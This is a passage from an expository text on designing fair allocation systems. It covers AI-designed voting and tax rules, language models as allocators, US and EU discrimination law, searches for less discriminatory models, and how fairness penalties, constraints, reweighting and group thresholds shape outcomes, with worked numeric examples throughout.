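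The district had surveyed families about the hours they preferred, but a preference doesn't reveal whether a parent would accept an earlier start so that teenagers elsewhere could sleep longer. Families might have answered differently if the district had shown them several complete timetables with the effects on their own school. The designers could also have limited how far any school's hours moved, although that would have protected the schools that already had the best times.

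### Votes

Raphael Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried optimising directly for votes in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). Four players received unequal numbers of coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60% and was then shared out according to a rule. After playing under two rules, the players voted for the one they preferred.

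Suppose one player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the other three have 4 each and put in everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Three simple rules give these results:

| How the rule shares out the fund | Richer player ends with | Each poorer player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in | 8.9 | 7.8 |

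The researchers trained an AI on simulated players that imitated how people had played and voted, and rewarded it for winning votes. Its rule then won majorities among real players against all three of these. It resembled the third, but gave very little back to anyone who put in less than about half their coins.

Unlike Boston's parents, these voters had experienced both options. But the AI's success depended on who was in the majority. In the example, three players gain from the third rule and one loses. If three players instead had 10 coins each and the fourth had 4, and all of them put in everything, the three richer players would get 16 each under the second rule and 13.6 under the others. A self-interested majority would choose the second rule, leaving the poorest player with 6.4 coins instead of 13.6.

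Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority. A minimum that no vote can remove can reduce that danger, but somebody other than the majority has to set it. Votes in a short game for small sums are also weak evidence of what tax system the same people would accept.

### A designer's formula

In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues themselves chose equality times productivity as the objective for tax policy. A program learned to set income tax rates to maximise this product in a simulation where workers gathered materials, built houses and traded. In an early version, published in 2020, the product was 16% higher than under a standard tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez.

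Productivity was the workers' total income, and equality was

1 − Gini × N/(N − 1),

where N is the number of workers. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same. The extra factor makes equality exactly zero when one worker has everything.

The product of equality and productivity is a generalised Gini function with particular welfare weights. With four workers, an extra coin counts 2 for the poorest, 1.33 for the next, 0.67 for the third and nothing for the richest. With two workers, the product is twice the poorer one's income, so the formula becomes maximin and picks (5, 5) over (7, 4). The weights change with the number of workers. Some people would defend them, but a designer who chose the formula because it looked balanced would have adopted them without noticing.

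Later simulations used language models as the workers. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Seth Karten and colleagues simulated up to 100 workers, each with a persona drawn from US census statistics on income and demographics. Each worker decided how much to work, while another language model proposed tax rates, starting from the current federal tax brackets. The researchers reported higher social welfare than under Saez's formula, and further gains when the workers could vote.

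Making the simulation realistic also builds the existing distribution into it. Suppose two people are equally able, but discrimination holds one's wage at $24 an hour while the other earns $30. A simulation that infers ability from wages will treat the first as a fifth less productive. The planner may compensate the lower-paid worker through the tax system, but it can't recommend ending the discrimination, because the simulation doesn't represent it.

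The language models may also apply assumptions from their training text about how, say, a cleaner or a single mother responds to a tax rise. A designer could check for this by swapping the personas' demographic details, keeping wages and preferences the same, and seeing whether the agents choose different working hours. The agents' votes are predictions of how people might vote, and can't give a policy the consent of real voters.

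### Language models without a formula

An organisation could also let a language model allocate something and set the trade-off itself. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models as allocators. Each handed out factual questions and maths problems, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The researchers counted each task as a work opportunity that benefited its recipient. Return was the number of correct answers relative to their computing cost, and the overall score was (1 − Gini) × return.

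For comparison, a fairness-first rule gave each task to the recipient with the fewest tasks so far, and an efficiency-first rule chose among the recipients with the best returns. The last column of the table shows the scores recalculated with the AI Economist's version of equality.

| Allocator | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Return | Score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness-first rule | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 | 36.2 |
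| Efficiency-first rule | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 | 28.0 |
| Random assignment | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 | 15.6 |

Random assignment outscored 15 of the 20 models, and the efficiency-first rule outscored all 20. Yet the rule's fairness was 0.25, the score that would result if three recipients shared all the work and nine got none. Shi and colleagues multiplied fairness by efficiency so that an allocator couldn't do well by sacrificing either one completely, but a large enough gain in one can still make up for almost any loss in the other. The efficiency-first rule beat random assignment this way, with less than a third of its fairness but 3.6 times its return.

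With 12 recipients, 1 − Gini also can't fall below 1/12, even if one recipient gets everything. The AI Economist's version removes that floor. With this small correction, the efficiency-first rule falls below random assignment and eight of the models, and random assignment beats 19 of the 20 models. A ranking that changes this much with a detail of the formula is poor evidence about which allocator is best.

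But the models' weakness doesn't depend on the index. Using the fairness-first rule for a random 60% of the task sequences and the efficiency-first rule for the rest would give an average fairness of about 0.68 and a return of about 72, though recipients in any one sequence would still face only one of the rules. No model matched either figure, so a different balance between the two goals can't fully explain why the models did worse than a mix of two crude rules. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which saw only the last three turns, while the rules used running totals.

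Newer systems have replaced these models, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones. The experiment is more useful for showing what can shift an allocation when nobody has specified the trade-off. Several models rated highly as chatbots relied heavily on the recipients' initial ability ratings, even when actual results differed, and so preserved the old ranking of recipients.

The instructions also affected fairness. Threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across the ten models tested and lowered the return by about 6. Limiting answers to one sentence reduced DeepSeek-V3's fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. An administrator who asked for shorter answers to save money could therefore unintentionally change who got the work.

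## What the law allows a designer to measure and adjust

A designer must comply with discrimination law when setting a system's weights. The law also restricts which data the designer can collect to check whether the system disadvantages a group.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a lender demands a higher credit score from women. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another without enough justification. In the example of groups A and B, the health programme ignored group membership and ranked everyone by cost, but this ranking burdened B more.

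A neutral rule can still be disparate treatment if someone chose it for its effect on a group. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for federal agencies, accepts this in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). One of its examples is an employer who targets staff with a particular pension status, assuming they are older.

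An unequal effect is not illegal by itself. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of an employment case. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

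European Union (EU) law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage and is not an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The two can be hard to tell apart. To prevent tampering, a Bulgarian electricity company put meters at least six metres up in districts where most residents were Roma, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it because of the residents' ethnic origin, even though the policy covered everyone in those districts.

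### Measuring a gap

To compare groups, a designer must know who belongs to each. American mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race, but federal rules generally forbid lenders from asking applicants for other consumer loans. For those loans, lenders and regulators often estimate race from surnames and addresses. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a Black person is five times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The estimated probability that the applicant is Black is then 5/6, or about 83%.

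The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, criticises this method in the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*. It cites high error rates for minorities and objects to inferring discrimination from a gap that is itself inferred. These are good reasons to distrust a single estimate, but researchers can often put limits on the error. Elzayn and colleagues did this for tax audits by checking their estimates of race against voter records. The range of possible gaps was wide, but even the smallest was large.

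New York City requires a measurement every year. Since July 2023 it has enforced a law under which employers who rely heavily on an automated tool for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit and publish a summary. For each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group.

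The law sets no fixed threshold for disparate impact, but federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact if one group's pass rate is less than 0.8 times the highest group's. This is known as the four-fifths rule. For example, when firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took an exam for promotion to lieutenant in 2003, 25 of the 43 White candidates and 6 of the 19 Black candidates passed. The pass rates were 58% and 32%, a ratio of 0.54.

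### Correcting a gap

New Haven discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The firefighters who had done well sued for disparate treatment and won in the Supreme Court in 2009. The court held that the city had discarded the results because of race, without strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. An employer in this position risks a lawsuit whether it keeps the results or discards them.

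The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bars employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex, which rules out some corrections that fairness researchers propose.

Designers have more freedom to change a test before anyone takes it. In the New Haven case, the court said employers could consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity, regardless of race. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that developers can likewise consider race while building a model without necessarily engaging in disparate treatment.

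The Office of Legal Counsel takes the stricter view that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Under this view, an employer who switches to an equally good test because it has a smaller racial gap would seem to be discriminating intentionally, even though the third step of a disparate-impact case encourages that switch.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

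For a designer, the third step means looking for another model that works about as well and has a smaller gap. Such models often exist. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and that 400 in A and 350 in B would repay. It trains two models that each approve 660 loans.

| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Impact ratio | Loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 380 (76%) | 280 (56%) | 0.74 | 35 |
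| Second model | 365 (73%) | 295 (59%) | 0.81 | 35 |

Several models can make the same number of mistakes but about different people, mostly applicants near the cut-off. A developer can produce many such models by changing which information they use, how complex they are, or even the random numbers used in training. If the developer uses race only to compare the finished models, the chosen model can still give two applicants with the same file the same decision.

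In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Emily Black and colleagues (2024) argue that because such alternatives are common, lenders, employers and landlords should have a duty to make a reasonable search for them. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates lending, reported that its staff had used free software to build alternatives to credit card companies' scoring models. These appeared to reduce racial disparities while predicting about as well. Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun (2024) developed a method for simple linear models that either finds a less discriminatory model with the required performance or proves that none exists.

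*Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, 2024) examines what such a search can achieve. One difficulty is that a model with a smaller gap on past applicants may not have a smaller gap on new ones. If a developer tries 500 models and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that result will be partly due to luck, so the developer needs to test the chosen model again on new data.

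Differences in base rates also limit how far the gap can shrink without losing accuracy. In the example, a perfect model would approve 80% of A and 70% of B. Equalising those rates would mean refusing 50 people in A who would repay, accepting 50 in B who would not, or some of each. That is at least 50 mistakes among 1,000 applicants, so no model with equal approval rates could be more than 95% accurate. Both models in the table are only 84% accurate, so this limit still allows for a much more accurate model with equal approval rates.

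Finding the best possible alternative can take an impractical amount of computing, but Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas show that methods that need little computing often find good ones. They also warn that an alternative chosen only to suit the firm can leave customers worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group.

People also disagree about how much accuracy a firm should have to give up. The lender Upstart let a civil rights law firm examine its model, and the two sides ended the process in 2024 without agreeing on when an alternative model performs well enough to replace the original. A rise in defaults of a tenth of a percentage point, which looks trivial in a test, could cost a lender with $5 billion of loans up to $5 million.

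A search can also miss the best alternative if the firm defines its goal too narrowly. For example, the care management model that predicted chronic conditions selected many more Black patients than the one that predicted costs. The first model is an equally effective alternative if the purpose is to prevent emergencies, but not if it is to find expensive patients.

### US federal policy since 2025

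In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability wherever they could. The largest change for lenders so far is the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that reinterprets the 1974 law against discrimination in lending. Federal regulations had recognised disparate impact under that law for nearly fifty years. The CFPB now reads the law as covering only intentional discrimination, because it has no wording about effects, unlike employment and housing law. The agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

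Two groups of plaintiffs are trying to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May, together with a community organisation and two fair-lending consultancies. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the CFPB ignored evidence and misread the law. The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

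On 7 August, the FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind. It had previously brought them under the lending law and under its general power to stop unfair business practices, but it now believes that neither authorises them. It will still pursue lenders for intentional discrimination.

Federal agencies have also withdrawn support for special purpose credit programmes, which direct loans to people who would otherwise struggle to get them. A bank might offer Black first-time buyers help with deposits. The lending law exempts such programmes from its ban on discrimination if they meet the regulator's standards. Under the new rule, profit-making lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. In June the CFPB withdrew its 2020 advice on how to set up a programme, which it called "now outdated", according to Law360's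 *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. In August seven agencies rescinded 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to offer these programmes (Volkova, 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

A lender needs no exemption to favour people on low incomes, because income is not a protected characteristic. But if it chose a low-income district to reach Black borrowers, a regulator could treat the district as a stand-in for race.

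### What remains in statute, the courts and state law

Agencies can stop enforcing a law, but only Congress can repeal it. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court has recognised it in housing law since 2015. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion on employment leaves private lawsuits and state law in place. But under the opinion's narrower interpretation of the statute, employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and background checks and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise.

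The law on lending is less certain. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the 1974 law covers disparate impact, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The FTC relies on that change to dismiss the older regulations, but the same change weakens the CFPB's new reading just as much. The law protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

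States can enforce their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. England's 2020 exam model also judged people partly by the records of earlier students. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover automated hiring tools. A company that operates nationwide may therefore still need to test for gaps that federal regulators no longer pursue.

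### The argument about quotas

The FTC argues that the only reliable defence against a disparate-impact claim is to balance results between groups, because almost every rule affects some group more than others. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who offered to give $10,000 to charity if anyone could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group. Heriot had not had to pay. The agency also objects to blaming an institution for disparities that began elsewhere.

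In 1989 the Supreme Court similarly warned that judging employers on raw statistics would leave many of them no practical option except quotas. It therefore required the person suing to identify the practice that caused the disparity, and Congress kept that requirement in 1991. With that requirement and the business-necessity defence, an employer who can justify its test shouldn't need a quota. The warning is more convincing when a firm settles or changes its practices because proving its case would cost too much.

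The National Fair Housing Alliance replies that the CFPB found no example of racial balancing in five decades of impact rules for lending. It says that lenders have instead changed policies such as how they count untaxed income. Someone with $30,000 in untaxed benefits has more to spend than someone who earns $30,000 before tax, so a lender that treats them alike underestimates how much the first can repay. Correcting this helps everyone with untaxed income, whatever their race. The Alliance adds that lending isn't zero-sum. This is true when a lender finds more people who will repay, but not of the two models above, since the second approves 15 more people in B and 15 fewer in A.

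The main concern is that models will build past discrimination into new decisions, and that firms will have little reason to look for it. The two consultancies in the lawsuit sell testing for such discrimination, so they have a financial interest in the rules. They say they have already lost work because of the change. If true, this suggests that some lenders were testing their models mainly because of the law.

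A ban on intentional discrimination can miss cases like the care management software, because nobody has shown that its makers meant to disadvantage Black patients. But impact rules elsewhere in American law had not exposed the problem either, and it was academic researchers who discovered it. Much of the disparity also began outside the software, and the two sides disagree about whether an organisation should be held responsible for passing on a disadvantage it did not create.

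### Sensitive data in the European Union

European designers face tighter limits on measurement. The EU's data protection law prohibits organisations from processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The ban does not cover sex or age, so an employer can usually compare how a system treats men and women but may be unable to check for differences between ethnic groups.

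The EU's AI Act adds an exception that lets developers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period. Developers who have no data on people's ethnicity may still need to ask for it or estimate it.

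Finding a bias also does not entitle an employer to give every member of the disadvantaged group extra points. EU law permits some positive action, but in cases about jobs for women the Court of Justice has rejected automatic preferences. It has allowed employers to favour a woman over an equally qualified man only if they consider each candidate's individual circumstances. A fixed bonus in a formula does not meet that condition.

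In 2026 the EU's Parliament and Council agreed to postpone the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Existing discrimination law applies in the meantime, but it covers only certain characteristics. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that a system can sort people into new classes that do not correlate with those characteristics, and so reinforce social inequality without breaking most discrimination laws.

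## Putting fairness into the optimisation

A designer who has chosen a fairness criterion, and knows which adjustments the law permits, still has to build it into the calculation. Suppose the health programme in the example of groups A and B keeps ranking people by recorded cost but wants to share its 100 places more equally. Let C be the total recorded cost of the people it selects, and G the difference between the two groups' numbers of places. The programme can treat fairness as:

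- a constraint: maximise C, subject to G ≤ g
- a penalty: maximise C − λG
- a second objective: find every allocation that no other allocation beats on C or G without doing worse on the other.

The largest gap the programme will accept is g, and λ is how much recorded cost it will give up to narrow the gap by one place. A constraint must be met however much recorded cost is given up, while a penalty sets in advance how much to give up for each place. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) takes a view closer to the penalty: people in the greatest need should have some priority, but there should be a limit on what is given up to provide it. If fairness is treated as a second objective, the designer can see the available trade-offs before choosing one.

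A penalty can miss a reasonable compromise. Suppose a lender can choose between a profit of 100 with a gap of 10, a profit of 85 with a gap of 5, and a profit of 80 with no gap. The constraint G ≤ 5 selects the middle option, but no value of λ does, because λ would have to be at least 3 for the middle option to beat the first and at most 1 for it to beat the last.

### Why the units matter

Without a penalty, the programme gives 74 places to A and 26 to B. The effect of setting λ to 200 depends entirely on how the programme measures C and G.

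| Recorded cost in | Gap in | Places to A | Places to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Places | 63 | 37 |
| Thousands of dollars | Places | 50 | 50 |
| Dollars | Selection rates, from 0 to 1 | 74 | 26 |

In the first row, the optimiser narrows the gap until closing it by one more place would lose more than $200 of recorded cost. Measuring cost in thousands of dollars makes the penalty a thousand times stronger relative to cost, so the gap closes completely. Measuring the gap in selection rates instead of places divides it by 500, which makes the penalty too weak to matter.

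*Unleashing Linear Optimizers for Group-Fair Learning and Optimization* (Alabi, Immorlica and Kalai, 2018) gives a safe way to set the weight λ. Let R be the difference between the best and worst possible values of the objective, and suppose the optimiser gets within ε of the best penalised score. The remaining breach of the constraint is at most (R + ε)/λ. In the example, R is about $103,000, so a λ of 103,000 guarantees a gap of at most one place. This is very cautious, since a λ of 450 already closes the gap.

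The form of the penalty also affects the allocation. If the programme penalised G² instead of G, a λ of 200 would give 51 places to A and 49 to B, rather than 63 and 37, because squaring makes the penalty for a large gap far heavier. *Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) warns more generally that different fairness measures can lead to very different solutions.

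On the COMPAS records, *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports that a penalty weight (λ) of 0.3 cut the parity gap from 0.171 to 0.132, while accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.8%. Another team could reuse that weight only with the same formula and units. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) finds that many penalty methods keep the gap small when accuracy is low but quickly lose control of it as accuracy rises. A designer should therefore report the gap a system achieves, because readers can infer little from the weight alone.

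### Before, during or after training

*Reweighting* changes the data before training. Suppose a lender's records cover 500 people from each of two groups, of whom 400 in the first and 350 in the second repaid. A common method gives each record the weight

(share of people in the group × share of people with the outcome) ÷ share of people with both.

People who repaid then count 0.94 each in the first group and 1.07 in the second, while defaulters count 1.25 and 0.83. In the weighted data, 75% of each group repaid, so group no longer predicts repayment. Amsterdam reweighted the data for its welfare fraud model. The method is simple, but it doesn't guarantee any particular gap between the groups in the final decisions. It would have no effect on the health programme, whose model already predicts every cost exactly and so has no errors to reweight.

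*Constrained training* changes how the model learns. Alekh Agarwal and colleagues published an influential version, the reductions method, in 2018. It works as a game between a learner, which looks for the model with the smallest

error + Σ multiplier × breach of each constraint,

and an opponent, which raises the multiplier on any constraint the model breaches. The learner then trains again. The multipliers only change how much each possible mistake costs, so an ordinary training program can do the learner's part.

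Suppose the single multiplier in the health programme's version starts at zero, and the opponent adds $5 for every place of difference after each proposal. The learner first proposes 74–26. The multiplier rises to $237 and the learner proposes 61–39. At $349 it proposes 55–45, and at $402 about 53–47. The proposals approach 50–50 and the multiplier approaches $450, which is the recorded cost the programme would regain by allowing one place of difference. A constraint therefore has a price too, but the designer learns it only after solving the problem.

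In classification, the learner may switch repeatedly between models that violate different constraints. The method then keeps several models and picks one at random for each decision, so two people with identical data can get different decisions.

*Separate thresholds* leave the model alone and change the cut-off for each group afterwards. The health programme could admit people in A whose costs are above $9,000 and people in B whose costs are above $8,100. Both figures correspond to a need of 90. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, point out that a cut-off implies a view about mistakes. If correct decisions cost nothing and the scores are calibrated, the best cut-off is

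cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative).

A cut-off of 0.5 gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, while a cut-off of 0.2 gives a false negative four times the weight of a false positive. Using 0.5 for one group and 0.2 for another therefore weights the same mistakes differently depending on the group. That may be justified if a refusal does more harm in the second group, but a program that searches only for equal rates doesn't test whether it does.

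| Method | Group data in training | Group data for each new decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Yes | No |
| Reductions | Yes | No |
| Separate thresholds | Only for the records used to set the thresholds | Yes, or an estimate |

*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) is a toolkit that sets a threshold for each group, using a second model to estimate people's groups when they haven't been recorded. It tries every combination of thresholds, which is quick for two groups but slows sharply as groups are added. With 100 possible thresholds per group, two groups have 10,000 combinations and five have ten billion.

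### When equal places are the right correction

Requiring equal places corrects the bad proxy perfectly in the original example. Each group gets 50 places with a need cut-off of 90, exactly as if the programme had measured need. This works because need really is equal in the two groups. The constraint gives the same 50–50 split whatever the truth is:

| Need in B runs evenly from | Split by need (A–B) | Split by recorded cost | Split with equal places |
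|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50–50 | 74–26 | 50–50 |
| 20 to 100 | 44–56 | 71–29 | 50–50 |
| 0 to 80 | 100–0 | 100–0 | 50–50 |

In the second case, requiring equal places underserves B, since about six people in B lose places to less needy people in A, but it is still much better than ranking by cost. In the third case the constraint does harm, because ranking by cost was already right and it gives 50 places to people in B with needs below 80 instead of people in A with needs above 80.

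The cost records don't show which case applies. Weerts and colleagues point out that a designer who uses statistical parity to correct biased measurements therefore has to assume something about the groups' true rates. Even if the assumption is true, it may not be enough to justify parity. Suppose a disease is equally common in two groups but often causes no symptoms in one of them. Equal treatment rates would require doctors to treat more people in that group without any evidence about which ones are ill, and needless treatment can have serious side effects.

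### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of solutions at which one goal can improve only if another gets worse. One way to trace it is to solve the constrained problem repeatedly, tightening the limit each time. The last column of this table gives the total needs of the people selected, which the programme has no data on.

| Places to A–B | Gap | Total recorded cost | Total need |
|---|---|---|---|
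| 74–26 | 48 | $913,000 | 9,385 |
| 60–40 | 20 | $910,000 | 9,480 |
| 55–45 | 10 | $907,000 | 9,495 |
| 50–50 | 0 | $902,500 | 9,500 |

Cutting the gap from 48 places to 20 lowers total recorded cost by only 0.4%, while removing the last 20 lowers it by twice as much. The first steps away from an optimum usually worsen the objective only slightly, because the people who swap places in those steps have nearly equal scores.

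Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, consider an organisation that accepts or rejects people and measures fairness with a single score based on each group's average benefit. They prove that every rule on the frontier applies a sharp cut-off to people's probability of success, though the cut-off may differ between groups. If a group has any other kind of rule, the organisation can shift acceptances between people in that group with different probabilities in a way that raises its own gain and leaves the group's average benefit unchanged. The fairness score stays the same, so the original rule was not on the frontier.

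Surprisingly, the cut-off can be an upper limit, so the organisation accepts the people *least* likely to succeed. This can happen when acceptance helps people who succeed and harms those who don't. Suppose a treatment is worth +1 to a sick patient and −1 to a healthy one, while the clinic gains 1 for treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one. A patient with a 90% chance of being sick expects a benefit of 0.8, and a patient with a 40% chance expects a loss of 0.2. The clinic expects to gain from treating either. If it has to bring this group's average benefit down to match another group's, it can turn away the first patient and still gain from treating the second.

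In one simulation, Wilms and Heitz found that once the permitted gap fell below 0.18, the best rule for one group accepted only people below a cut-off. A rule can be Pareto-optimal and still indefensible, because Pareto optimality depends only on the two quantities the designer chose to measure.

They trace the frontier by trying a grid of upper and lower cut-offs for each group and discarding every combination that another one beats. With 1,000 values per group, they tested four million rules. The calculation needs only the distribution of success probabilities in each group, so an auditor can estimate the frontier without building a better model. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) similarly estimate the best possible trade-off between accuracy and equal true positive rates from probabilities and group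 data alone. A lender whose system falls well short of such a frontier could improve its fairness, accuracy or both.

A model may still apply separate cut-offs to different groups after group membership is removed from its inputs. Using census records, Wilms and Heitz examined a constrained-training method that had no access to people's group. It still learned to apply roughly separate cut-offs to the two groups, because other characteristics revealed group membership. A legal limit on explicit group thresholds may therefore not cover a model that does much the same thing implicitly.

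The theorem covers one fairness score at a time. Equalising both false positive and true positive rates involves two scores, and may require a lottery. The theorem also assumes that the organisation can use a different rule for each group. This helps explain why Gupta and colleagues found that lotteries sometimes helped when everyone faced the same rule.

The trade-off frontier between accuracy and fairness is also fixed only for the information available. According to *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), researchers have improved accuracy and fairness together by collecting more data or accounting for bias in the data they had.

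### What fairness costs

Faulty records can make a fairer allocation look worse than it is. In the health programme's table, moving to equal places lowers total recorded cost by 1.2%, which looks like a loss, but raises the total need of the people selected by 1.2%. The apparent loss comes from scoring the allocation against the same records that caused the problem.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applies this reasoning to COMPAS. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai dispute critics' claim that fairness constraints reduce accuracy and so lead courts to release more people who will reoffend. They argue that accuracy is measured against arrests, and that police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. They cite figures showing that Black people make up 29% of drug arrests but only an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. If a constraint corrects only for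 that bias, they argue, the lost accuracy does not make society less safe.

In one study of mortgages, a fairness constraint raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494 and increased false positives by 362%. The records showed which applications lenders had approved, not which borrowers repaid, so a "false positive" was an applicant whom a past lender had refused. The increase is therefore weak evidence of how many new loans would default.

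The logic is sound, but the correction has to be about the right size. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's own results for 621 Black and 623 other defendants can be used to check whether it is. They tested statistical parity and equal error rates separately, comparing each with its own ordinary model.

| Model | Black defendants flagged as high risk | Others flagged | Rearrests missed, Black (of 262) | Rearrests missed, others (of 179) | Accuracy on rearrest |
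|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, first test | 218 | 82 | 107 | 124 | 74% |
| Statistical parity | 14 | 9 | 250 | 171 | 66% |
| Ordinary model, second test | 296 | 135 | 62 | 89 | 77% |
| Equal error rates | 156 | 63 | 133 | 128 | 76% |
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 0 | 262 | 179 | 65% |

The parity model reached near-equality by calling almost everyone low risk, and was barely more accurate than flagging nobody. Biased arrests can't account for its poor accuracy. Even if Black defendants really reoffended at the rate at which other defendants were rearrested, about 29%, there would be some 178 reoffenders among them, and a model that flagged 14 people would miss at least 164. The model also missed 47 more rearrests among other defendants, for whom the argument about biased arrests is much weaker. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could overcorrect, and this one seems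 to have done so.

Their second test supports them better. Accuracy hardly changed, but among Black defendants, the constrained model wrongly flagged 69 fewer people and missed 71 more rearrests. Accuracy counts these mistakes as equally bad, and many people would not. The model also failed to equalise the error rates on these outcomes. It wrongly flagged 7.5% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested, compared with 2.7% of other defendants who were not rearrested.

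So the loss from making criminal justice fairer may well be smaller than the drop in accuracy suggests, but these results don't show that it is zero. Because the records contain only arrests, a court could calculate the loss under several assumptions about how far arrests overstate reoffending in each group, and check whether its decision depends on which assumption it uses.

### Equality that helps nobody

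*Levelling down* means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Alabi and colleagues give the example of a lender that must never approve a bad loan and can equalise men's and women's rates exactly only by rejecting every application.

Separate thresholds are prone to this problem because they can't make a model more informative about the group it serves badly. If a disease test separates sick from healthy people better in A than in B at every cut-off, a designer can equalise both error rates only by degrading A's results, for instance by deciding some cases at random. Degrading A's results matters less when places are scarce because, as Weerts and colleagues note, someone in B can have the job interview that an applicant in A misses.

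Levelling down shows up as a shrinking gap between groups with no improvement in any group's own results. Detecting it requires each group's results before and after the change, not just the gap. One alternative to requiring equality is to set a minimum for every group. Suppose the test finds 90% of sick people in A and 70% in B. Lowering A to 70% would satisfy equality, but a floor of 85% requires finding more sick people in B, which usually means more false alarms there. Delaney and colleagues' toolkit can maximise accuracy subject to such a floor.

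### Unfairness inside a group

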